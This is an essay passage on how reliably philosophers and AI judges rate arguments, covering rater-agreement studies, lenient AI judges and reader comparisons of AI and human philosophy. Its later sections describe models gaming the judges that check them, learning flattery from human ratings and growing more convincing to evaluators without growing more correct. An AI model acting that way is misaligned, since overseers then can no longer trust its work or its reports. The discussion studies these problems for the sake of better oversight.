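Discussion can bring people's ratings closer together because they notice mistakes or because they want to get along. Emery Cooper's rechecking suggests that mistakes explain a good deal of the initial disagreement. Before she saw the others' scores, she rechecked most of her own, with the best AI judges' ratings available for comparison. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which was most of the improvement she could have made. She thought the AI ratings had helped much less than looking again. Her rechecked ratings probably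 influenced the final average, so the true improvement may be smaller. An overseer could still use the method with little effort by rereading the four pages and her own verdict before she sends them back.

Many of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently, demanded different amounts of detail or misjudged what proportion of a critique was true. After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. On one critique, raters held opposite views about whether the conclusion was correct but agreed closely about the critique's strength. This is the clearest evidence in the study for the thesis about arguments and conclusions, though it is only one case.

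### Where raters stayed apart

Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters disagreed about how much anyone proposing this would already have taken that right into account. The published overall scores range from 0.13 to 0.70.

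The third is more troubling for the thesis. The text's position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs at birth, and said it seems strange to call the first free to walk and the second unfree when both live with the same constraint. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The rating depends on whether the rater shares the critic's intuition, and people who already think poverty limits freedom are more likely to share it.

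Cooper and colleagues concede that they sometimes had to judge conclusions. If a text rests on the claim that God exists and the critique simply denies it, nobody can rate the critique's correctness without a view about God. They found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have found otherwise. Arguments about pigs often depend on intuitions about suffering, so a hospital could have to judge conclusions more often than they did.

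Another of their examples shows how much a rating can depend on knowledge of ethics. A text compares selecting a deaf embryo during fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and selecting the embryo isn't bad for the child, who would not otherwise have existed. The defense of the pig experiments relies on much the same principle. Many people find the principle plausible at first, so the critique looks fairly strong. But moral philosophers have raised serious objections to the principle, and a rater who takes these into account should give a lower score. The raters tried to balance the principle's initial plausibility against these objections, and didn't always agree on how to do so.

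An overseer who did not know those objections could only give the higher score. Skill at rating arguments therefore overlaps with first-order ethical expertise. Cooper and colleagues conclude instead that arguments should come with more of their context. An overseer could follow their advice by asking an AI system to list the known replies to the four pages, but she would then have to judge whether the list was complete and fair.

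### Newer models

Cooper and colleagues mostly compare AI judges using a ranking error. They check whether a model ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert did. If it does, the error is 0, and if it doesn't, the error is the gap between the expert's two scores. Reversing an excellent critique and a terrible one therefore produces a much larger error than reversing two similar ones. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

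They chose this measure partly because simpler ones can mislead. The average critique scored only a little over 0.3. A judge who gave every critique that score without reading any would have had a lower squared error than all but a few of the leading models, even though identical scores can't separate the good critiques from the poor ones, which are the majority.

Letting a model reason at length before it answered generally made little difference. In ten comparisons of models with and without this reasoning, it lowered the ranking error in six, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

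Those models date from 2025, and later ones are better judges. In an evaluation reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Extra reasoning may have started to help, but the evaluation was too small to be sure.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., August 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, a model's score on it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain errors, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The index combines this score with scores from two other tests, of logical consistency and decision theory. In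 August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91.

The best model got 98 percent of the questions right on the decision theory test, which is multiple choice and has correct answers. The best scores for rating arguments were well below the maximum. Models apparently become reliable at answering philosophical questions with definite answers before they can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores for rating arguments will approach the maximum in about a year.

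An AI judge that reached the maximum would agree with the experts about as well as their noisy ratings allow, but it could still be wrong. A judge that noticed a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points, so the dataset can't identify judges that are better than the people who made it.

### The counterexample game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong, as Gettier did with knowledge. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had AI models do both sides of this work:

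1. Drucker, a philosopher, writes a short definition. A friend, for instance, is someone you like who also likes you.
2. A model describes a case that the definition gets wrong.
3. Another model, or another copy of the same one, revises the definition to deal with the case.
4. The models repeat the second and third steps with the revised definition.

They did this for 20 concepts, including friends, games, lying and forgiveness. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A counterexample was valid if the definition actually got the case wrong.

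All five people accepted a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. A stressed professional may get no fun out of poker, but poker is still a game. All five rejected a counterexample to a definition that required neighbors to be close. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbors live two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside. They disagreed about the definition of accusing someone as saying that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three thought this refuted the definition, one thought the definition handled it, and one found the definition ambiguous.

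On average, the human raters accepted 32 percent of the 60 counterexamples. Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 and accepted 60 percent. Five people rated 60 cases each, which gives 300 human verdicts to compare with the model's. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 |

When Opus 4.5 rejected a counterexample, the human raters agreed 90 percent of the time, but when it accepted one, they agreed only 47 percent of the time. An overseer who trusted the human verdicts could therefore let the model discard counterexamples and lose only a few good ones, but she would have to examine every counterexample it accepted.

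### How well the human raters agreed

Pairs of human raters gave the same verdict on between 57 and 78 percent of the counterexamples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for these pairs and was 0.42 between the human majority and Opus 4.5. By these figures, people seem to agree with the model more than with one another.

The comparison is misleading, however, because kappa depends on how often each judge says yes. The human majority and Opus 4.5 agreed on 68 percent of the counterexamples. So did two of the human raters, and their kappa was only 0.26. If two people each accept 32 percent of cases at random, they will agree about 56 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. A person who accepts 32 percent and a model that accepts 60 percent will agree by chance only about 46 percent of the time. The same 68 percent agreement therefore gives these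 results:

- two people: (0.68 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.27
- a person and the model: (0.68 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.41

The model's leniency thus raises its kappa, even though the leniency is a disagreement with the human raters. A majority vote is also steadier than one person's verdict, which raises the kappa further. Averaged over all the pairs, people agreed with one another 68 percent of the time and with Opus 4.5 64 percent of the time.

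Because of such oddities, some researchers use other measures. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) uses Gwet's AC2 and reports that several AI models agreed less closely with a teacher's ratings of counterarguments than students did.

Even with these corrections, the human raters in Drucker and Mahowald's study agreed more than chance would predict. Their ratings of each counterexample's importance were also positively correlated, at 0.23 to 0.52 between pairs of raters. The raters shared some standard, but two of them could easily have reached opposite verdicts on any one counterexample.

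### Longer definitions that were no better

The hospital might hope to use this procedure to define a phrase such as "severe suffering". It could have one AI system propose a definition, another attack it and a third repair it, repeating this until the attacks failed.

Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest that the hospital would get a very long definition. In their longest runs, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. By Opus 4.5's ratings, accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 percent to 9 percent over the full run. By the end, the models were mostly repairing faults that weren't there, often by adding another exception to a list. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help.

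Attacks on the definitions failed increasingly often, but as far as Opus 4.5 could tell, the definitions' accuracy stayed the same. An overseer who measured progress by the number of failed attacks would have thought the definitions were improving and let the process continue for 48 rounds too many.

This result warrants caution because the accuracy grades come from a model that the human raters found too lenient, and some of the models in the longest runs were already old. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't ask people to play the game for 50 rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but a few of them working together for an afternoon might also end up with lists of exceptions.

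### AI judges that accept too much

In both studies, models gave good marks to work that experts rejected. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus 4.5 arose because the model accepted a counterexample that the person didn't. In one case, the model offered children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of a game. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, but Opus 4.5 said it was, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. Cooper and colleagues' rubric would give no credit for that appeal to authority.

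*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* measures the problem for a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, using critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or lower. The model gave 0.9 or more to 29 percent of those written by AI and 10 percent of those written by people. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its scores. But Cooper and colleagues had used AI judges to help select the AI-written critiques for the dataset, so these may have been unusually good at fooling AI judges.

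Training on a few hundred expert ratings largely fixed this. The trained model gave none of the bad critiques a score of 0.9 or more. It also kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not simply memorized their original wording. The experts' standard is evidently consistent enough for a model to learn and apply to new critiques.

If an AI system wrote the hospital's four pages and also checked them with a lenient judge, the overseer would receive a favorable report even if the argument were bad. She could ask for a judge trained on expert ratings, but a system optimized to score well with that judge might find its weaknesses. The same post describes this danger as a likely major challenge.

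### Why one group agreed more than the other

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measured agreement. Raters in Cooper and colleagues' study could give any score from 0 to 1, while Drucker and Mahowald's kappa compares yes-or-no verdicts. Four of Cooper and colleagues' raters gave one critique of approval voting, a system where people vote for as many candidates as they like, overall scores of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. These scores are close, but if the raters had accepted critiques they scored above 0.3 and rejected the rest, they would have split two against two. An overseer has to make this kind of yes-or-no decision, so she should expect more disagreement with a colleague than the small differences between scores suggest.

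Cooper and colleagues' raters also had a rubric several pages long, with instructions for handling ambiguous texts, obvious points and irrelevant remarks. Drucker and Mahowald's raters had four categories and a scale for importance. They had no rule for resolving disagreements about whether a definition was ambiguous.

Discussion explains the rest of the fall in the distances, but even before it, every rater was closer to the final average than GPT-5 was. Drucker and Mahowald report only verdicts that their raters gave separately. Those raters might also have agreed more after eight hours of discussion.

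The tasks also differ in how much they rely on intuition. To rate the Aunt Dahlia critiques, a person can reason about what each premise implies. There is little to reason about when judging whether rule-free make-believe is a game, and the human raters often gave a brief verdict such as "seems totally fine". Many moral premises also leave little to reason about. The hospital's overseer could expect colleagues to agree more readily on whether the four pages answer an objection than on whether a borderline experiment causes "severe suffering".

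### A small circle of raters

The evidence that experts can agree comes from very few people. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the larger dataset, so an AI model's score mostly measures its agreement with her. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* lists four of the six raters as authors, and the other two helped with the project. The six raters share interests in decision theory and AI safety, and one of them, Caspar Oesterheld, is a computer scientist who has published on Newcomb-like problems, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced the first release, called the dataset "half-baked", though of very high quality compared with typical AI datasets.

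Raters may agree because they work together and have learned the same habits, or because they were chosen for their agreement. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) describes an older study of argument quality in which researchers picked three experts from a pool of seven because those three had agreed in a pilot. A group chosen this way will probably agree more than three other experts would.

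The raters could also often tell who had written a critique, because AI-written prose was frequently obvious even though the dataset hid each critique's source. AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. Two raters who marked down anything that sounded like an AI would therefore have agreed quite well without following the arguments. That shortcut would be useless to an overseer, because everything she reads comes from an AI system.

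Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), two AI models compared the coherence of replies to hateful posts. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, but one of them reached only 0.21 with human experts on the same task. Anyone who saw only the models' ratings would have thought them reliable. Experts in philosophy could also share a mistake, with no better-informed group to reveal it.

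A common background doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Drucker and Mahowald's five raters all came from the University of Texas at Austin, yet some pairs barely agreed more than chance. Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed more, evidently for some reason besides a shared background, which may have been a better rubric, an easier task or more uniform opinions. Having philosophers from a rival tradition rate the same critiques with the same rubric could help show which.

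## Readers comparing AI-written with human-written philosophy

The hospital's overseer would have little trouble with longer pieces of AI philosophy if they were as weak and easy to spot as many of the AI-written critiques that Cooper and colleagues' raters saw. Several researchers have asked readers to compare AI writing with a philosopher's, either to tell the two apart or to say which is better. Most of these experiments used models that are now years old, and most of the readers were not philosophers.

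### Picking out the real Dennett

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept four of the model's answers to each. Readers saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's or, in the online group, the one by a human philosopher. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

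| Readers | Number | Correct choices | Share of answers they recognized, if they guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

The researchers had expected the experts to pick Dennett's own answer about 80 percent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. They did hardly better than the blog readers, so years of studying Dennett's work helped little beyond a general familiarity with philosophy.

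An expert who chose a machine's answer judged that it sounded more like Dennett, not that it was better philosophy. Readers could also have used superficial clues, such as a turn of phrase, to find the real answer. GPT-3 has long been obsolete, so we can't infer precisely from the scores how today's models would do, though a newer model would presumably be harder to detect. But the experts still chose wrongly about half the time, even though they could compare each answer with what Dennett was known to think, an advantage the hospital's overseer lacks.

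### The machine and The Ethicist

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's when they didn't know the source. However, the human answers came from undergraduates, which is a low standard for comparison.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, another OpenAI model that has since been superseded, with a professional philosopher. Kwame Anthony Appiah of New York University answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not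 differ significantly. In an earlier part of the research, 501 American adults slightly preferred an older model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

The readers in these studies were laypeople, but Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used GPT-4 and collected these ratings in 2023. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies as an example to reduce differences in style, and used only dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

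When readers had to choose between unlabeled replies by GPT-4 and Appiah, laypeople chose GPT-4's 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the business students 51.3 percent. If expertise in ethics helped people see faults that others miss, the experts might have favored Appiah. But only 11 experts made these choices, so the result is compatible with a true rate of choosing GPT-4's reply anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. It can't show whether ethicists judge moral advice better than laypeople, or even differently.

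### Why the preferred advice may be wrong

These readers had no list of correct answers to check against. Someone who calls a reply "more morally correct" is saying that it fits their own moral views, which may be mistaken. If most readers thought that pigs' suffering hardly mattered, they would probably give high marks to advice that ignored it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes the same point with a mathematical example. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger. It would be bad at mathematics, though people who share that belief would like its answers.

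Readers may also rate AI-written texts higher because of their prose. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which they thought could explain part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style explains their result too. Meincke and colleagues matched the style as closely as one example allows, but they acknowledge that their participants judged the advice's substance and delivery together.

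A reader who sees one answer to each dilemma also can't notice a fault that appears only when several answers are compared. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, researchers found that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people do and had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not share. A hospital that asked such a model whether it may use pigs, and then whether it must stop using them, might get inconsistent answers, each of which could read well by itself. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that higher ratings don't make a model's advice "actually more sound".

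The ratings don't settle whether Appiah's advice was better. The column's dilemmas are hard enough that reasonable people would disagree about many of them, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that studies of AI's ethical ability on such questions should be read skeptically. But the ratings do show that an overseer can't tell much about whether a reply is right from how thoughtful it seems, because old models could already seem thoughtful to most readers.

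### Philosophers reading newer work

Philosophers' impressions of AI writing have changed quickly. In interviews for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers complained that models were vague and avoided taking a position. When someone pointed out a problem, a model would produce a convincing-looking correction that left the problem in place. In four of Meincke and colleagues' dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, participants who had read both replies were less willing to choose the AI than participants who had read neither, perhaps because Appiah said clearly what to do and GPT-4 was more abstract.

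A year after those interviews, the philosopher Jason Bridges asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word essay against T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a theory that bases morality on principles nobody could reasonably reject. In his prompt, he supplied the objection that the theory neglects people as particular individuals. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025) published the essay and called it "alarmingly competent". This was a single essay with no human-written one for comparison, and readers knew that ChatGPT had written it.

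In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein says he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. He compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal decided later that month to prohibit AI-authored work.

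The article shows that a current model, closely directed by a philosopher, can produce work that a good journal will publish. It is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because Goldstein did much of the judging before submission. The editor also described publication as an experiment, so curiosity may have influenced the decision.

Some referees think they can already recognize AI-written papers by their faults. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Graham Harman says that the papers he suspects have faults that would justify rejecting a human author's paper too. In one, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. But Harman would take a good AI-written paper for a person's work if nothing made him suspect it, so his experience can't show that AI papers are usually bad or that referees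 usually catch them.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, have organized a more systematic trial, the AI Philosophy Competition. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI had to do most of the writing, although entrants could guide it, and they had to report how they had produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and at least ten other philosophers. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and a further $5,000 is available for creative methods. Forethought is paying for the competition. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

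The competition's organizers want to find out how good AI is at philosophy, and the best essays should give a rough idea. But there are no human-written essays for comparison, and the judges know that an AI did most of the writing. So the results can't show whether these philosophers could tell AI work from a colleague's, or which they would prefer without knowing the source.

The contest results may show whether the judges agree, but only if several judges score the same essays separately and the organizers publish those scores, not just a list of winners. Even if the judges agree, the results won't show whether laypeople or computer scientists would have picked the same essays, because only philosophers are judging.

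The methodology reports could be as informative as the rankings. An entrant who generates 200 essays and submits the best three has done a great deal of judging before the committee reads any of them. If an entrant with no training in philosophy won this way, that would be some evidence that outsiders can recognize good philosophy, unless the entrant had left the selection to another AI, in which case it would be evidence of that AI's judgment instead. A commenter on the announcement expects the winning methods mostly to compensate for weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway. If so, the methods would reveal little of lasting use about how to direct such work.

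Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* praises the judges but notes that the panel leans toward technical areas, where AI might be expected to do better. It suggests that the judges might find the essays poor, or might find AI work in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, as good as human work. In the second case, the essays would succeed partly because of their proofs, which are the easiest part of philosophy for people to check. The result would therefore be least informative about essays without proofs, such as the hospital's four pages.

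### One AI idea among three from an encyclopedia

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau designed a smaller test that does compare AI philosophy with human work. He set it out in Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a prediction market where people bet with play money:

1. Pfau recruits three judges who have philosophy degrees or are studying for one.
2. Each judge reads short summaries of four ideas. Three come from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work, and are new to that judge. An AI produced the fourth.
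3. The judge ranks the ideas by how impressive each would be if a peer had thought of it.
4. The AI passes with that judge if its idea comes third or higher. It passes the whole test if at least two judges pass it.

Pfau's design addresses one weakness in the claim that people can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Readers who admire Parfit had usually heard of him before they read him, but Pfau's judges don't know the encyclopedia's ideas, so they can't rely on the ideas' fame. The summaries also describe earlier views so that the judges can tell how original each idea was.

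The pass mark is very low, however. If a judge ranked the four ideas at random, the AI's idea would avoid last place 75 percent of the time. With three such judges, the chance that at least two would pass it is:

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 0.84

Judges with no ability to tell good philosophy from bad would therefore pass the AI about 84 percent of the time. A pass would mean little unless somebody had already shown that the judges were competent. A failure would be more informative, because judges choosing at random would fail the AI only about 16 percent of the time.

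A trader on Manifold also pointed out that whoever chooses the encyclopedia's ideas could help the AI by choosing dull ones, or could bias the result when writing the summaries. Pfau planned to share the selection with the previous judge and to include ideas of varying interest, but he would still pick the AI's ideas to give them the best chance. He meant to run the test in late 2025, but in February 2026 the question was still unresolved, and traders put the chance of a pass at 15 percent. They evidently expected the judges to notice a real difference, since random rankings would have made a pass likely.

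### What an author's name tells a reader

Pfau tries to hide which idea came from an AI, but in July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that readers are right to care whether an AI wrote what they read. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his case at length. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he points out that readers have limited time and often can't assess every detail, especially outside their specialty. They therefore need evidence about how good the evidence in a text is. He counts expert authorship as a reason to think a text deserves attention, just as publication in a demanding journal is.

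Schwitzgebel also thinks approving a text is a poor substitute for writing it. An expert who chooses each word responds to distinctions they may not be able to name. Someone reading an AI's draft can easily let an approximate word stand without noticing that they would have chosen another. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that philosophers should never use AI.

To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose 30 of every 100 essays by experts are good, but only 5 of every 100 by an AI system are. A reader who accepts 80 percent of good essays and 20 percent of bad ones would accept 24 good and 14 bad essays from the experts, but 4 good and 19 bad from the AI.

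| The reader's ability | Chance that an accepted expert essay is good | Chance that an accepted AI essay is good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of good essays and 20% of bad ones | 63% | 17% |
| Accepts 99% of good essays and 1% of bad ones | 98% | 84% |

The reader in the first row should trust the same favorable impression much less if an AI wrote the essay, but authorship matters less for the better judge in the second row. The argument also assumes that experts write better philosophy than AI systems do. Schwitzgebel asserts this, but one commenter thought it could be challenged. If AI systems became better at philosophy than the experts, the same reasoning would favor AI authorship.

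The overseer at the hospital loses this cue, because everything she reviews comes from an AI system. One commenter sometimes found a passage by Claude hard to follow and realized he had no confidence that it made sense at all. With human authors, he had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. When the overseer gets stuck on a paragraph of the four pages, she can't tell from her confusion whether the reasoning is subtle or garbled. She may waste an afternoon on a garbled paragraph or dismiss the best point in the essay.

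Patrick Lin, a philosopher who commented on the post, recommends refusing to read AI-written work as a way to manage a crowded reading list, since AI lets people produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. An overseer can't refuse, because reading such work is her job. She also can't decide what deserves her time by correctness alone. Kenny Easwaran, one of the competition's judges, reported a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers. Several dozen appeared to solve open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

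### Judging the text alone

The strongest reply is that an argument's quality depends on what it says, so readers should judge that directly. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine a man who wakes to find that he has written an excellent philosophy paper in his sleep. The referees accept it unanimously before they learn how he wrote it. Eva and colleagues think the journal should still publish it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy, and they would say the same if an AI had written it. Referees already review papers without knowing who wrote them, partly so that an author's status won't affect the verdict.

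Knowing who wrote a text can affect readers' verdicts. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed 423 people the same replies from Appiah and GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's reply 53.7 percent of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8 percent when they did. Eva and colleagues could call this prejudice, since the words were identical, while Schwitzgebel could call it a sensible use of evidence by people who weren't sure of their own judgment. The experiment can't show which description is right.

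The story about Bob doesn't quite answer Schwitzgebel's argument, because it stipulates that the paper is excellent and that every referee has seen this. Schwitzgebel is concerned with readers who can't be sure of the quality, and he agrees that authorship wouldn't matter if they could. A more radical view, published in Leiter Reports (2026), is that philosophy resembles literature and expresses a particular person's history and outlook, so it is "crucial where one's ideas come from". Anyone who holds this view would reject the verdict about AI-written papers however good the referees were. But a hospital that wants to know whether its experiments wrong the pigs has less reason to care whose outlook an argument expresses.

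Judging only the content is also hard. The philosopher Matthew Braham compared his own marks for 49 short exam answers with Claude's. He found that he had been more lenient with neat handwriting and had gone through runs of leniency and harshness as he tired, even though he had lecture notes to mark against and was trying to assess only what the students had written. Fluent prose could similarly influence an overseer, who has no such notes.

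Eva and colleagues propose a safeguard that would restore some of the missing evidence. A journal would consider an AI-written paper only if at least one human sponsor had read it, checked its citations and vouched for its quality. The journal might also limit each philosopher to one such paper a year. A sponsor with something to lose would have a reason to read carefully. But sponsors approve words they didn't write, and Schwitzgebel distrusts that kind of assent. At the hospital, the overseer would be the sponsor. The board would take the four pages seriously because she had approved them, and it would have no better evidence of their quality than her judgment.

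## Philosophers, machine-learning researchers and generalists as overseers

Suppose the hospital's board has three applicants for the overseer's job: a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher who trains AI systems, and a generalist, such as an editor or a retired judge, with no training in either field. No study seems to have asked all three groups to judge the same AI-written philosophy. Meincke and colleagues' comparison of laypeople, business students and ethics experts came close, but it included very few experts and no group of machine-learning researchers. The board therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about what each applicant would notice.

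### What a philosopher would recognize

The overseer had never seen the defense of the pig experiments put quite this way, but many moral philosophers would find it familiar. In the 1890s the English writer Leslie Stephen remarked that the demand for bacon is good for pigs, since without it there would be none. In 1914 the campaigner Henry Salt called this reasoning "the logic of the larder". He replied that people who use it confuse existing with not existing, as if a pig could be waiting somewhere to benefit from being born. A philosopher who knew this exchange would recognize the old argument in the four pages and could check whether they include a reply to Salt's objection.

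A 2024 essay contest gives a small example of what judges from different backgrounds notice. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the contest attracted 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model alone. Thane Ruthenis won the $6,000 second prize for an essay that defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately. Three of the judges published criticisms of the essay.

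| Judge | Background | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| David Manley | Philosophy | The definition covers only one thing that philosophers do, and theoretical physicists do it too. The formal model may fail when one thing, such as a tree, could exist in many incompatible forms. |
| Bradford Saad | Philosophy | Many of the interesting ideas had appeared in earlier Rationalist writing. The essay theorizes about philosophy without showing much familiarity with it. |
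| Linh Chi Nguyen | Research on risks from AI | Many claims don't follow from the arguments before them, and the essay rarely considers reasons to doubt its conclusions. |

Saad knew the work of the Rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, moderately well. He thought he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if, like many of his fellow philosophers, he had not known this work at all. A philosopher is therefore good at spotting repetition only in literature she has read. Nguyen also suspected that others had already discussed many of the ideas, but she didn't name any earlier work.

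These comments are too few to show that the judges' training explains the differences. The two philosophers also disagreed about Rudolf Laine's essay, which won the top prize. Laine argued that much of wisdom comes from applying the stored results of past experience rather than working out a solution on the spot. Saad, who nominated the essay for a top prize, found this distinction persuasive, but Manley doubted that it explains what makes a judgment wise.

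People outside philosophy can pay for knowledge of its literature. In 2020 S. Reason offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason 2021) responds to critics who said that LessWrong had "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy. An overseer could now ask an AI system to do this kind of search, and it might well find Salt's reply, but she would still have to decide whether that reply defeats the new version of the argument.

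### What a machine-learning researcher would suspect

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings. People compare several answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If raters like answers that agree with them, the system learns to flatter. If they like essays that answer two objections, it learns to include two objections, whether or not they are the important ones. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made a model better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

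A machine-learning researcher who knows this will ask how the system produced the four pages. She might ask how many drafts it wrote and how this one was chosen. She could also ask the system the same question as if she were from an animal-welfare charity. If it then wrote four equally confident pages against the experiments, she would know that its conclusion depended on who was asking. The hospital should then give no weight to the fact that the system reached that conclusion, although the argument could still be sound. Somebody has to assess the premises to find out, and knowing how training works helps little with that.

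A philosopher could learn in an afternoon how to rerun a question under a different client's name, whereas a machine-learning researcher would need years to learn the literature on animal ethics. Philosophers need more than an afternoon to understand the less obvious effects of training, but some are studying the subject. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer program that teaches graduate students in ethics and the philosophy of science about AI and computation.

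People can also have technical knowledge without knowing which philosophy is worth imitating. Those who want AI systems to be better at philosophy often suggest training them on textbooks and academic papers. Some academic philosophy would be good training material, but the people suggesting this may not have the taste to tell which, and a critic who raises this worry may not have it either. Published papers also leave out most of the arguments their authors tried and abandoned, so a system trained on them would get few examples of that judgment. Poor taste could do more damage in someone choosing training material than in an overseer reviewing an essay, because the choice could affect every essay the system writes.

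### What a generalist has to gain and lose

Generalists, such as editors or retired judges, have no school of thought to defend and no need to impress philosophy departments or journal referees. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a former philosophy graduate student recalled feeling pressure to be dogmatic to impress employers. One professor had a cynical theory that authors shouldn't mention an interesting flaw in their own argument, because a referee who finds it might recommend publication so that he can write an easy paper pointing it out.

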